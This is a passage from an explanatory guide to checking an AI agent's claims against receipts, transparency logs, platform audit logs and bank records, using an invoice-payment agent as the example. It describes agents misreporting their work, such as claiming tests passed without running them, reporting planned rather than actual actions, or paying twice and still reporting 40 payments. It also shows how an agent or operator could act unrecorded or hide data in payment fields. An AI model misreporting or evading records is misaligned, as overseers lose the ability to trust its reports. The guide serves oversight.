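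Stored counts become more useful as logs get longer. Kuan cites the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. If 200 of 17,600 records were missing, nobody would notice by reading the rest, but a stored count would show it immediately.

A timestamp token from an outside authority gives weaker protection. The operator can't reuse the token for a version of the log rebuilt later, but the authority receives only a hash and doesn't know which log it belongs to. An operator could therefore obtain tokens for two versions and choose later which to show. The company can prevent this by requiring the operator to send each token as soon as it is issued.

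### How a transparency log works

Transparency logs like the one in Sello became established through Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013 to protect websites. A browser accepts a site as genuine if a company called a certification authority has issued it a certificate, but an authority can issue one to an impostor by mistake. A site's owner can search a public log of certificates for any issued for the site that the owner never ordered.

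Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify the log as a Merkle tree. Each entry $d_i$ has a hash $h_i$, and each pair of neighbouring hashes has a joint hash:

$$h_i = H(0 \,\|\, d_i), \qquad h_{01} = H(1 \,\|\, h_0 \,\|\, h_1).$$

The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

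```
                    root
              /              \
         h0123                h4567
        /     \              /     \
     h01       h23        h45       h67
     / \       / \        / \       / \
   h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
```

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Suppose $d_7$ is the bank's receipt for the fourth payment. To prove that the tree contains it, the log supplies three hashes: $h_6$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{0123}$. The company then

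1. computes $h_7$ from the receipt,
2. combines $h_6$ and $h_7$ into $h_{67}$,
3. combines $h_{45}$ and $h_{67}$ into $h_{4567}$,
4. combines $h_{0123}$ and $h_{4567}$ into a root, and compares it with the signed one.

If the two roots match, the receipt is in the tree. This is an *inclusion proof*, and it reveals nothing readable about the other seven entries.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the company saved the signed root when there were six entries. The log now supplies $h_{0123}$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{67}$, and the company computes both roots from them:

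$$\begin{aligned} \text{root}_6 &= H(1 \,\|\, h_{0123} \,\|\, h_{45}), \\ \text{root}_8 &= H(1 \,\|\, h_{0123} \,\|\, H(1 \,\|\, h_{45} \,\|\, h_{67})). \end{aligned}$$

If the results match the saved and current roots, the first six entries are the same in both trees. If the log's operator had removed or changed $d_2$ in the meantime, $h_{0123}$ would be different, and the operator could not find a set of hashes that produced both roots.

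A missing entry may only be delayed. When somebody submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed maximum delay. The log may also serve a root that is as old as that delay, so an entry may not be visible for up to twice as long. The company should wait twice the maximum delay before it treats a receipt as missing.

### Logs that show different histories to different readers

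A dishonest log operator can show different trees to different readers, an attack called *equivocation*. For example, it could show the company a tree that leaves out the fourth payment and show the company's auditor the true one. Both would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each proof refers to the tree that reader has seen all along. Laurie and colleagues concede that their checks don't prevent this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

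Readers can detect the attack by comparing the signed roots they hold. If the company and its auditor have different roots for the same number of entries, the log operator's own signatures prove misconduct. If the numbers of entries differ, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the log operator can't produce. Laurie and colleagues call this exchange "gossip" and leave its design to others.

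Witnesses can make the comparison for readers. A witness stores the last root it signed, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and countersigns only if the proof is valid, so an honest witness never signs two conflicting roots. *Notarized Agents* traces the practice to CoSi, a protocol from 2016.

This protection depends on how many countersignatures readers require. Say there are $n$ witnesses and readers require $k$ signatures. To maintain two histories, the log needs two groups of $k$ witnesses. These groups share at least $2k - n$ members, all of whom must be dishonest. With five witnesses, deceiving readers who require four signatures takes at least three dishonest witnesses. If readers require three signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. If they require only two, the log can show each history to a different pair of honest witnesses.

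Witnesses compare hashes, so they can confirm that everyone sees the same history, but they don't know whether the bank submitted all its receipts.

### What makes people submit their records

A Merkle tree cannot force a certification authority to log a certificate. Certificate Transparency relies on browsers for that, because its designers intended browsers to refuse unlogged certificates. An authority that skipped the log would then be selling certificates that don't work.

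For payments, the equivalent would be a bank that refuses any request without proof that the request has been logged. No bank is likely to do this soon, but a company can get a similar effect by running its own gateway as the only route to the account. The gateway submits each request to an outside log and contacts the bank only after the log confirms the submission. As a result, payments stop when the log is unavailable.

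### SCITT and its proposed profile for agents

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. The architecture, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), has a firmer status than the drafts for agent receipts because the IETF published it as a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026.

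In SCITT, an *issuer* signs a statement and sends it to a *transparency service*. The service checks the signature, applies its published rules for what it accepts, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed proof of registration. (SCITT calls this proof a "receipt", but it comes from the log, whereas an agent's action receipt would be the statement inside.)

Birkholz and colleagues require that nobody can change, delete or reorder entries, that everyone with access sees the same sequence, and that auditors can check afterwards whether the service followed its own rules. Services must offer inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so a company choosing a service should insist on both. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any statement without a proof of registration, which protects the company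 from relying on unregistered records but does not produce the missing ones.

Toraman's draft applies SCITT to agents. It wraps each action receipt in a signed envelope that names the issuer and the chain. Before registering the receipt, the service must

- check the envelope's signature with a key that it has tied to the named issuer,
- check the receipt's own signature, and refuse the receipt if it can't obtain the key for that,
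- check that the chain named on the envelope is the chain named in the receipt.

Without the last check, an operator could file the fourth payment under another chain's name, and a search for the company's chain would miss it.

If the operator registers every receipt as it is made, it can't later rebuild the log or remove entries from its end without contradicting the registered copies. But the company has to query the service itself, because a proof handed over by the operator shows only that the record is in some version of the log. Toraman doesn't specify who should watch for a second version or how.

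The profile is not ready for use. Toraman's draft expires on 16 February 2027, and its reference software does not yet produce the envelope fields that registration requires. Nobody has published a repeatable demonstration with an outside transparency service. The profile has no way to register a hash in place of the receipt. Nobody can withdraw an entry, so the company would have to decide beforehand what may go into the log. For 40 invoices, checkpoints sent to the company's own mailbox offer most of that protection today.

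### When a log returns only some of the matching entries

An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log has returned every receipt matching the company's search. If twenty receipts match and the log returns only ten, all ten will pass the check. *Notarized Agents* notes that receipts can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as the company querying the wrong log or the log's search index not covering the relevant field. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, doesn't index every header field, so it may not support a search by token hash.

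The paper offers three remedies, none of which Sello's first version includes.

The log's operator can sign a statement that the list it returned is complete up to a given number of entries. If an omitted entry from that range turns up later, the company has signed evidence that the statement was false. The signature alone does not prove that the list is complete.

The company can also download the entries and search them itself. It saves the signed root before the first payment and again after its receipts should have appeared, then fetches every entry added in between. It uses a consistency proof to confirm that these entries account for the difference between the two roots, so it can tell if the log's operator has refused to supply any. At Sello's 467 bytes per receipt, a million entries take up 467 megabytes.

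Finally, the bank can submit each receipt to several independent logs, so that a receipt stays hidden only if every log omits it. This requires more work from the bank, and it doesn't help if one firm runs all the logs.

Downloading seems the best choice for a single batch of payments, since it doesn't require trusting the log's search results or extra work by the bank. It means downloading a lot of data if the log receives many entries or the company has to check every day.

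### Heartbeats

If no new records arrive, the agent may be idle, the recorder may have failed, or somebody may be holding records back. A *heartbeat* is a record that the signer sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. It should contain the current record count and the latest hash.

Say the agent makes three payments before 2:05 and two more by 2:10, and the runtime sends the company a heartbeat every five minutes. The 2:05 heartbeat gives a count of three, and the 2:10 heartbeat gives a count of five. If the operator later cuts the log after record 3, the log won't match the 2:10 heartbeat. If the operator withholds that heartbeat, the company notices at 2:10 that it is missing and can ask about it while the evidence is fresh. Heartbeats therefore keep the operator from presenting an old checkpoint as the latest.

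*Notarized Agents* sketches a version in which selected services send heartbeats whether or not the agent calls them. The paper suggests sending these directly to the principal, because the operator could block them if they travelled through its network. Nobody has built this version. A missed heartbeat may just be a network fault, and one that arrives shows that the recorder was running but doesn't show that all the agent's actions passed through it.

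### Actions that leave no record

All these remedies protect records that somebody made. Let $R(A)$ stand for all the records that everyone together holds after the agent performs a set of actions $A$. If a further action $x$ involves nobody who records it, then

$$R(A \cup \{x\}) = R(A).$$

Zhao and colleagues' argument about an agent's own log therefore applies to all logs combined. Suppose the invoice agent pays all 40 suppliers correctly but also posts their account numbers on a website whose logs the company can't obtain. The bank's receipts, the witnesses and the heartbeats would look the same as if the agent had only paid the invoices.

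The company can make such actions harder by leaving the agent few ways to act without a record. It can

- give the agent its own accounts, only at services that log every use,
- keep the passwords and keys for those accounts in a gateway that the agent can't modify,
- block every other outgoing connection and log the attempts,
- put the block under the control of somebody other than the operator,
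- pay from a separate account that holds only the $86,000, with no overdraft, so that an unapproved payment leaves too little money for the approved ones.

The company can test the block by trying a forbidden connection from the agent's machine. To act on the internet without being recorded, the agent would now have to get past the block, which is much less likely than an agent using an open connection.

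But some actions would escape notice. The agent could put confidential data into the reference field of a legitimate payment, and the bank would record an ordinary transfer. It could read a payroll file on its own machine without contacting anyone. It could send a permitted email that persuades an employee to do something from the employee's own account. The block could also have a fault that the company's test didn't find, and a service that promises to log every use may lose some of its logs.

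The company should therefore limit its conclusion to the routes it controlled. Records can show that the agent made no other payments from this account and that the firewall recorded no other outgoing connections between 2:00 and 3:00, but they can't show that the agent did nothing else.

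## Reading an action's effects from platform records

The most direct way to check a payment is to look at the account it came from. In a *state read-back*, the principal retrieves the current state of whatever the agent was supposed to change and compares it with the expected result. Advani's test program caught false successes by comparing a database with its correct final state.

The company should read the platform's records through a login that neither the agent nor the operator holds. For example, if the operator downloads the bank's list of transfers and passes it on, the company still has to trust the operator. A read-only login is enough, and it can't be used to move money.

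For the 40 invoices, the company would

1. save the balance and the list of recent transfers before the agent starts,
2. retrieve both again once the bank has had time to update them,
3. compare the difference with the approved list.

The first step, checking the account before the agent acts, is easy to forget. If a bookkeeper paid INV-2291 last week, a company that checks only afterwards could credit the agent with the bookkeeper's payment, or fail to see that the agent paid the invoice a second time.

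The account balance is a quick first check. If the account started with $120,000 and no other money moved, $34,000 should remain. A second payment of INV-2291 would leave $32,159.50. But a correct balance doesn't show that each payment was correct, because paying one supplier $100 too much and another $100 too little leaves the same total.

The company should also search by account and period rather than by the transfer numbers in the agent's report. If the agent made 41 payments but reported only 40, looking up the reported numbers would not reveal the other payment.

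### When a read-back misleads

Browsers and intermediate servers keep cached copies of pages, so a checker may see a page as it was before the agent started. Some web applications also display a change before their server has confirmed it. A fresh request to the service's API (the interface it offers to other programs) usually avoids both problems.

Platform records can also be slow to update. Large services store data in several copies, which take time to sync, and many write their logs in batches. A transfer that is missing one minute after the agent's last call may appear five minutes later. Until the normal delay has passed, the company should record the transfer as "not yet visible" rather than "not done".

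A read-back also describes only one moment. If the agent makes a folder of contracts public for twenty minutes and then private again, the folder looks untouched at the end of the day, although strangers could have copied everything in it. A read-back can also happen too early, as when a payment looks fine on Wednesday and is returned on Thursday.

Finally, some actions leave no state that the company can read. Copying a file doesn't change the file, and the company can't look inside a supplier's mailbox to see whether an email arrived. For such actions, and for changes that somebody later undid, the company needs a log of events. Many services keep one, but they differ widely in what they record by default.

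### Cloud audit logs: AWS CloudTrail

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and its CloudTrail service logs activity in customers' accounts. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every account automatically has a free event history that covers the last 90 days and can't be altered by customers.

By default, this history contains only *management events*, such as creating or deleting a storage container. AWS classes reading or writing a file inside the container as a *data event*, so if the agent overwrote the company's file of supplier account numbers, the default history would not include the change. To record data events, the company has to set up a *trail*, which delivers log files to storage the company chooses. AWS may charge extra for recording these events.

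AWS's *How CloudTrail works* puts the average delay for these files at about five minutes but doesn't guarantee it. The company can keep the files for as long as it likes.

An administrator who can delete or reconfigure a trail can hide later actions from it. Companies with several AWS accounts can guard against this by using the main account to create an *organisation trail*, which the other accounts can see but can't modify or delete. If the company puts the agent in one of those other accounts and keeps the main account's login to itself, an operator with full control of the agent's account still can't stop the log. An optional integrity check shows whether anyone has changed a log file since CloudTrail delivered it.

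Each search of the event history covers only one account and one Region (a group of data centres), so someone who searches only Virginia won't find a server that the agent started in Frankfurt.

### Code-host audit logs: GitHub

GitHub keeps an audit log for each organisation that stores code there. The log records administrative events, such as adding a member or making a private repository public, along with the account responsible and the time. GitHub keeps these events for 180 days. It keeps *Git events*, which include uploading code (a push) and copying a repository, for only seven days and provides them only to customers on its enterprise plan. Those customers can stream the log to their own storage and keep it longer.

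The organisation's owners can read the log but can't edit past entries. An enterprise owner, who manages all of a customer's organisations, can pause or delete a stream, so the agent should not have an enterprise owner's rights.

Code is easy to read back. In the session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported "Done" after pushing to the wrong repository, and checking the right one would have exposed the mistake. Author names on code changes are less reliable because whoever makes a change can enter any name, so the checker should go by the account that pushed the change.

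### Mail delivery records: Microsoft 365

Suppose the agent also has to tell each supplier by email that its payment is on the way. The Sent folder is poor evidence, because anyone with access to the mailbox can delete messages from it. Microsoft 365 separately gives administrators a *message trace*, which lists each message's sender, recipient, subject, time and delivery status for the last 90 days. New messages usually appear within five to ten minutes. The trace doesn't include the messages' text, so the company has to get that from the mailbox or from a copy sent automatically to another address.

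For an outside recipient, "delivered" means the recipient's mail server accepted the message. That server may still put it in the spam folder or send back an error later, and the trace can't show whether anybody read it.

The trace identifies the sending address rather than the person or program that used it. Microsoft's mailbox audit log records more detail about who was logged in, and the standard plan keeps it for 180 days. But an administrator can exempt an account from mailbox auditing, so the company should check for exemptions before the task starts.

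### Bank records: Increase

Bank account records are harder for the account holder to tamper with than any of these, because the bank corrects a mistake by adding an entry rather than erasing one. Increase, the banking platform whose ACH transfers appear earlier, creates a record for each transfer as soon as someone requests it. The record contains the amount, the payee's account details, the current status, any return, and the API key or user that created the transfer. American banks have to keep account records for five years, although their websites may show a shorter period.

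| | AWS CloudTrail | GitHub audit log | Microsoft 365 message trace | Increase transfer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by default | Management events, but not reads or writes of files | Administrative events; Git events on the enterprise plan | Sender, recipient, subject, time, delivery status | Amount, payee, status, returns |
| Usual delay | About 5 minutes for a trail, not guaranteed | Usually short | 5 to 10 minutes | None for the request; about 15 minutes for the acknowledgement; days for a return |
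| How long it lasts | 90 days; a trail as long as the customer wants | 180 days; Git events 7 days | 90 days | Five years at American banks |
| Who can alter or stop it | Customers can't alter the history; administrators can change an ordinary trail | Organisation owners can't edit entries; enterprise owners can stop a stream | Customers can't edit it; administrators can exempt accounts from the separate mailbox audit | The bank |
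| Identity shown | The user, role or AWS service behind the call | The account, which may belong to a person or an app | The sending address | The API key or user |

Services change these defaults and vary them by subscription, so the company should look up the current values before the task begins. The shortest retention period sets the deadline for the check. If the agent also changes code, the company has seven days to save the Git events.

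### Accepted, authorised, settled, returned

A bank's record changes as the payment progresses. The sample receipt for INV-2291 dates from 10:00 New York time on Tuesday 6 October 2026. If the supplier has a business account that has since closed, the record might develop like this:

| Time | State | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Accepted | The bank has the request and holds $1,840.50 |
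| Tuesday, 10:15 | Acknowledged | The Federal Reserve has the transfer |
| Wednesday | Settled | The money has moved between the banks |
| Friday | Returned | The supplier's bank has sent the money back |

An agent that checked the account on Wednesday afternoon could truthfully report that the payment had settled, even though the supplier still had no money. If the supplier has a business account, the company should therefore check again after Friday, the second business day after settlement. For a consumer account, the 60-day window would run until 6 December.

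A return usually appears as a separate credit, while the original payment stays on the list. Someone counting only outgoing transfers on Friday evening would find all 40, in the right amounts, even though only $84,159.50 of the $86,000 had left the account for good. The company therefore has to check incoming money as well.

When a card's issuer *authorises* a card payment, it approves the amount and puts a hold on it, but no money moves. The merchant then has to claim the payment, often when it ships the goods, and settlement usually follows within a few days. If the merchant never claims it, the hold expires and the customer pays nothing. Even a settled payment can end in a refund or a *chargeback*, in which the issuer takes the money back after a dispute, sometimes months later.

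The company could require the agent to report each payment's state and when it read that state, for instance "settled as of Wednesday 16:00", rather than just "paid". This takes little extra work and prevents the agent from reporting a payment as made when it has only been accepted.

### An agent that logs in as a person

Suppose the agent uses the login of M. Ortiz, the bookkeeper named in the sample receipt, and the bank lists 41 transfers by "m.ortiz". The company knows that someone made an extra payment, but not whether it was Ortiz or the agent. The operator could blame Ortiz and Ortiz could blame the agent, since the bank's record is consistent with either account.

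When an agent and a person use the same credentials, a platform can't tell from the credentials which of them acted. CloudTrail has a field that marks calls made by an AWS service on a customer's behalf, but the field doesn't show whether an outside agent is using a bookkeeper's key. Network addresses and times may help if the agent runs on a server and the bookkeeper was on holiday, but an agent running in the bookkeeper's own browser would have the same network address.

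Giving the agent its own account avoids confusing its actions with Ortiz's. This would be a separate role on AWS, an app with its own name on GitHub, a separate address in the mail system, and an API key labelled "invoice agent" at the bank. The company can also limit this account to the permissions the task needs and close it afterwards without locking Ortiz out. The bank's list would then show whether the agent made all 41 transfers or Ortiz made one of them.

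Separate accounts show who acted only if nobody shares them. If Ortiz knows the agent's key, or the agent can read the passwords saved in Ortiz's browser, the account name on a record is weak evidence of who acted. The name also doesn't show which instruction led to a payment, or which agent made it if several use the same key.

An agent can also sign each web request. Under HTTP Message Signatures, a standard the IETF published in 2024, the sender signs chosen parts of the request, such as the address and a hash of the contents, and adds the signature to the request. If the sender doesn't sign the hash, an intermediary could change the contents, such as a payment amount, without invalidating the signature. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol similarly puts a shopping agent's signed identity into its requests, according to the payments company Eco.

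A signed request helps the company later only if the service records the verified identity in a log the company can read. Standards for this are still being developed. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, has set up a working group whose tasks include defining the boundary between users' own actions and those of their agents.

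### Payment mandates

Knowing which agent made a payment doesn't establish that anyone allowed it. Several new protocols address this with a *mandate*, a signed statement of what the agent may buy. The most detailed public protocol is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025.

AP2 is mainly designed for shopping. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes support for card payments and leaves real-time bank transfers for later, so it wouldn't cover the company's 40 ACH payments. But suppose the company also wants the agent to buy printer paper from one particular supplier for at most $500, without asking again. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, this would work as follows:

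1. The agent drafts two *open mandates*. The checkout mandate lists the permitted supplier and products, and the payment mandate sets the $500 limit. Both include the agent's public key.
2. A screen that no language model controls displays these limits to an employee, who approves them. The software behind the screen signs the mandates.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs a description of it, with a total of $420.
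4. The agent signs two *closed mandates* for this basket. Each contains a hash of the supplier's description, which ties the payment to the goods.
5. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token.
6. The supplier checks the checkout mandates and starts the payment.
7. The supplier and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The process is simpler if the employee is present at checkout, because they approve the finished basket directly and no open mandates are needed.

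The checks in steps 5 and 6 must run in ordinary program code, because AP2 treats any agent based on a language model as a potential attacker. An attempt to spend $600 would fail these checks even if the agent had concluded that the company wanted better paper.

The company should find out whose key signed the open mandates in step 2. AP2 lets the user sign them with their own credential, but it also lets the agent's provider sign on the user's behalf. In that case, the mandate shows only that the provider vouched for the employee's approval, which is little use in a dispute with the provider.

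AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, since otherwise the agent could buy the paper twice. This rule applies to the agent, so the company should ask the firm that holds its card details whether that firm will refuse a second payment under the same mandate.

#### Why a mandate doesn't prove delivery

The employee signs the open mandates before the agent chooses a basket, and the agent signs the closed ones before the supplier receives any money. If the card issuer then declines the payment, or the supplier goes bankrupt before shipping the paper, the mandates don't change. They can prove that the agent had permission to buy $420 of paper, but not that it spent the money or that any paper arrived.

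The receipts come later and prove more, but they don't prove the whole purchase. AP2's checkout receipt contains a status of "Success" or "Error", the issuer, the time, a hash of the mandate and, after a success, an order reference. It has no field for delivery. The documentation's example payment ends when the card issuer approves it, which is authorisation rather than settlement. So the company still needs its card statement to confirm the payment and a delivery note to confirm that the paper arrived.

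The Internet-Draft *draft-stone-vcap-ap2-binding-00* points out that AP2 doesn't define what counts as confirmation of delivery or how to verify it. It proposes holding the money in escrow until someone has verified delivery. That would suit goods whose arrival a third party can confirm, such as a parcel with tracking, but it would be harder to apply to a consultant's advice.

AP2 specifies how to check, in a dispute, that the mandates, receipts and basket belong together. Records that pass these checks are evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 doesn't cover storage or retrieval, so the company should save its own copies when the agent finishes.

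#### How far the payment protocols have come

It is too early to plan on using these protocols for ordinary payments. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, and version 0.2 still has a pre-release number, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. In late July 2026, Lumar, a software vendor that tracks such standards, listed AP2 as in early pilots and knew of no verified third-party production use.

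Mastercard and Google launched a companion format, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes a single signed record of what the consumer authorised, which consumers, merchants and card issuers would share. Mastercard has published the specification and a first implementation, and has contributed the format to the FIDO Alliance.

American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence on 13 October 2026. The customer approves a set of instructions, such as a merchant and a maximum price, and the agent receives a "proof of intent" token that it needs to obtain a payment credential. The framework has no live integrations yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). American Express has also promised to protect customers in future from charges caused by agents'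 errors, provided the agent sent it the authenticated instructions. It may reject claims in which the instruction was subjective, such as an order for the "best" product. Subjective instructions are hard to verify in any mandate, because a program can check whether an agent paid at most $500 for ten boxes of A4 paper but not whether it got "a good deal on paper".

EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents' payments. PYMNTS reports in *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) that card payments don't routinely carry information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Until they do, the company may hold a valid mandate that its card issuer has never seen.

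### What EU law requires

The company can't count on the law to ensure good records either. The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to *high-risk* AI systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The invoice agent probably falls into neither group.

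The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If the company's agent were high-risk, the operator would normally be the provider and the company the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, in designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
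| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period, at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period, at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the start and end of each use. The retention rules, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, apply unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

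These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant change.

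Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't prescribe a log format or mention signatures, hash chains or any other protection against tampering. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't mention logs and doesn't stop a provider from editing its own logs. An operator could therefore keep its logs for six months in a plain text file that it can rewrite at will, without breaking any explicit rule in these articles.

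Courts often consider unsigned business records and decide how much weight to give them, though an unsigned log is easier to challenge. *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, a Help Net Security article by the developer of a product for signing agents' logs, goes too far in arguing that logs have no value as evidence if someone can silently alter them. The article also names two standards, prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC DIS 24970, that were still drafts when it was published and may eventually settle what a log should look like.

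Better-protected logs could still miss important failures. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. A log might show that a manager approved all 40 invoices, but not that the manager clicked "approve" without opening the list.

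The articles also don't give the company a right to see the operator's logs. Authorities can request logs from a provider, but the deployer's duty covers only the logs it controls, and it may control none if the operator hosts the agent. The company's contract with the operator should therefore guarantee access to the logs and specify their format and retention period. For American suppliers with consumer accounts, the retention period should be longer than the 60 days in which a payment can still be returned.

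## Comparing the agent's report with receipts and platform records

Once the company has the agent's report, the operator's receipts and the bank's list of transfers, it can compare them. Accountants call this *reconciliation*. They match each item in one set of records to its counterpart in another, then explain any items that have no match.

Suppose the 40 invoices run from INV-2290 to INV-2329, and the agent paid 37 of them correctly. The other three went wrong in different ways:

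- The bank was slow to reply about INV-2317, so the runtime sent the request again. The bank accepted both requests and paid the supplier twice.
- The agent never submitted INV-2329, the last on the list. It was counting acceptances rather than invoices, and the extra payment brought the count to 40 one invoice too early.
- The agent paid INV-2291, but the supplier had closed its account. The money settled on Wednesday and came back on Friday.

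On Wednesday evening the agent reports 40 payments, the operator's log holds 40 successful receipts, and the bank lists 40 debits. INV-2317 and INV-2329 are both for $2,150, so the debits also add up to $86,000 and no total reveals a problem.

### The reconciliation procedure

The company can find all three problems if it

1. splits the report into claims that a record could prove wrong,
2. gives each claim an identifier that also appears in the records,
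3. matches the claims to receipts,
4. matches the claims to the platform's records,
5. searches the records for actions that nobody claimed,
6. classifies every mismatch.

#### Splitting the report into claims

The company should split the agent's statement "All 40 paid" into 40 claims, one for each invoice. It should take the invoice numbers from its own approved list, because an agent that forgot an invoice would probably leave it out of its report too. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking evaluations of agents, also relies on a set of items fixed in advance, so that omissions can be detected.

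*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection that Yang and colleagues sampled. It sorted the claims in agents' final messages into actions (63%), outcomes (32%) and things the agent said it had not done (5%). Each kind needs different evidence. "I pushed the changes" needs a record of the push, "All tests pass" needs a record of the test run, and "I didn't touch the settings file" needs a complete log in which nothing touches that file. In one session, the agent said all tests passed after searching through the test files without running them.

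An agent's report is a poor guide to what needs checking. In these sessions, agents mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan. For example, an agent that planned to pay 40 invoices but paid 39 may well report that it paid 40.

#### Choosing identifiers

The supplier's name and invoice number together can identify each payment. The invoice number alone is not enough, because two suppliers may both send an invoice numbered 1001. Nor are the amount and payee, because a supplier that charges the same fee every month receives several identical payments. ISO 20022, a message standard that many banks use, has a field for such an identifier. According to XMLdation, a firm that checks payment files, the payer assigns an "end-to-end" identifier of up to 35 characters, and everyone in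 the chain passes it on unchanged. For ACH payments, the company can put the identifier in the extra record of payment information that travels with the transfer.

An *idempotency key* is meant to prevent duplicate payments. The payer attaches it to a request, and the bank refuses any later request with the same key. If the runtime had derived the key from the invoice number, the bank would have refused the second payment of INV-2317. Banking Circle's *Initiate payments with pain.001 and pain.002* describes keys that last ten days and don't appear in any report, so the company would still need the invoice number for matching. At a bank with the same rule, the company would also need a new key to pay INV-2291 again within ten days.

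Claims about code need identifiers too. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims by agents in a live system that they had fixed a fault. It looked for the piece of code named in each claim and the place where the program calls it. Four claims failed, most often because the agent had given the wrong location. Ten claims from one system can't establish a general failure rate, but nobody could have checked them this way if the agents had only written "fixed".

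#### Matching claims to receipts

A program should do the matching wherever the identifiers allow it, since comparing two invoice numbers, for example, doesn't require a language model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used fixed rules for claims that named a file or command, and gave most of the others to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had accepted 37 of the 63 claims for which they saw no support in the log. Newer models may do better.

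Matching by similar wording is also unreliable. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that accepts a claim if at least half its words appear in the cited source. In 20 test cases, the rule accepted eight of the 11 unsupported claims. It would also accept the claim "Invoice 2291 paid, $1,840.50" on the basis of a bank entry reading "Invoice 2291 returned, $1,840.50". A stricter rule that also checked for conflicting numbers, names and statements accepted none of the 11 unsupported claims, and in a larger test it accepted about 7% of unsupported claims.

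Each claim also needs its own link to a receipt. Otherwise the agent could cite the second receipt for INV-2317 as evidence that it had paid INV-2329. Hu and colleagues simulated such swaps by moving genuine evidence to the wrong claim. Checks exposed 18% of the swaps when the citations and the action log were kept separate, 23% when the two shared a run number, and 99% when each receipt also recorded exactly which words of the report it supported.

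#### Matching claims to the bank's records

The company could find two of the problems from the receipts alone, because INV-2317 appears on two receipts and INV-2329 on none. It still has to check the claims against the bank's records, since a faulty or deceptive runtime could have written the wrong invoice number on a receipt.

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log that an agent's runtime kept about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the runtime revealed all 28.

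#### Searching for actions nobody claimed

Next, the company starts from the bank's list, crosses out one debit for each invoice, and looks at what remains. Here, the second debit for INV-2317 remains. If the agent had also paid someone who had no invoice, that payment would remain too.

The company should repeat the search for every other service the agent could reach. It will find many actions that the report doesn't mention. Most will be harmless, so it helps to begin with those that are hard to undo. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, only 0.3% of 355,942 actions matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Such a list is only a starting point, because an email that sends a confidential file to the wrong person may look like any other email.

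#### Classifying the mismatches

| What the records show | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A claim with no receipt and no platform record | The agent didn't act, or the checker searched the wrong account or dates | Search again by supplier and amount |
| A receipt with no platform record | The platform is slow to update, the request failed after acceptance, or the receipt is false | Wait out the normal delay, then ask the bank about the transfer number |
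| A platform record with no receipt | The agent acted outside the recorded path, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account | See which key or user made the request |
| Two platform records for one claim | A retry, or a payment in agreed instalments | Compare the times and amounts with the contract |
| The right identifier with the wrong details | The agent misread the invoice, or someone approved a change | Look at the original invoice |
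| A later entry that reverses the first | A return, refund or dispute | Read the reason given |
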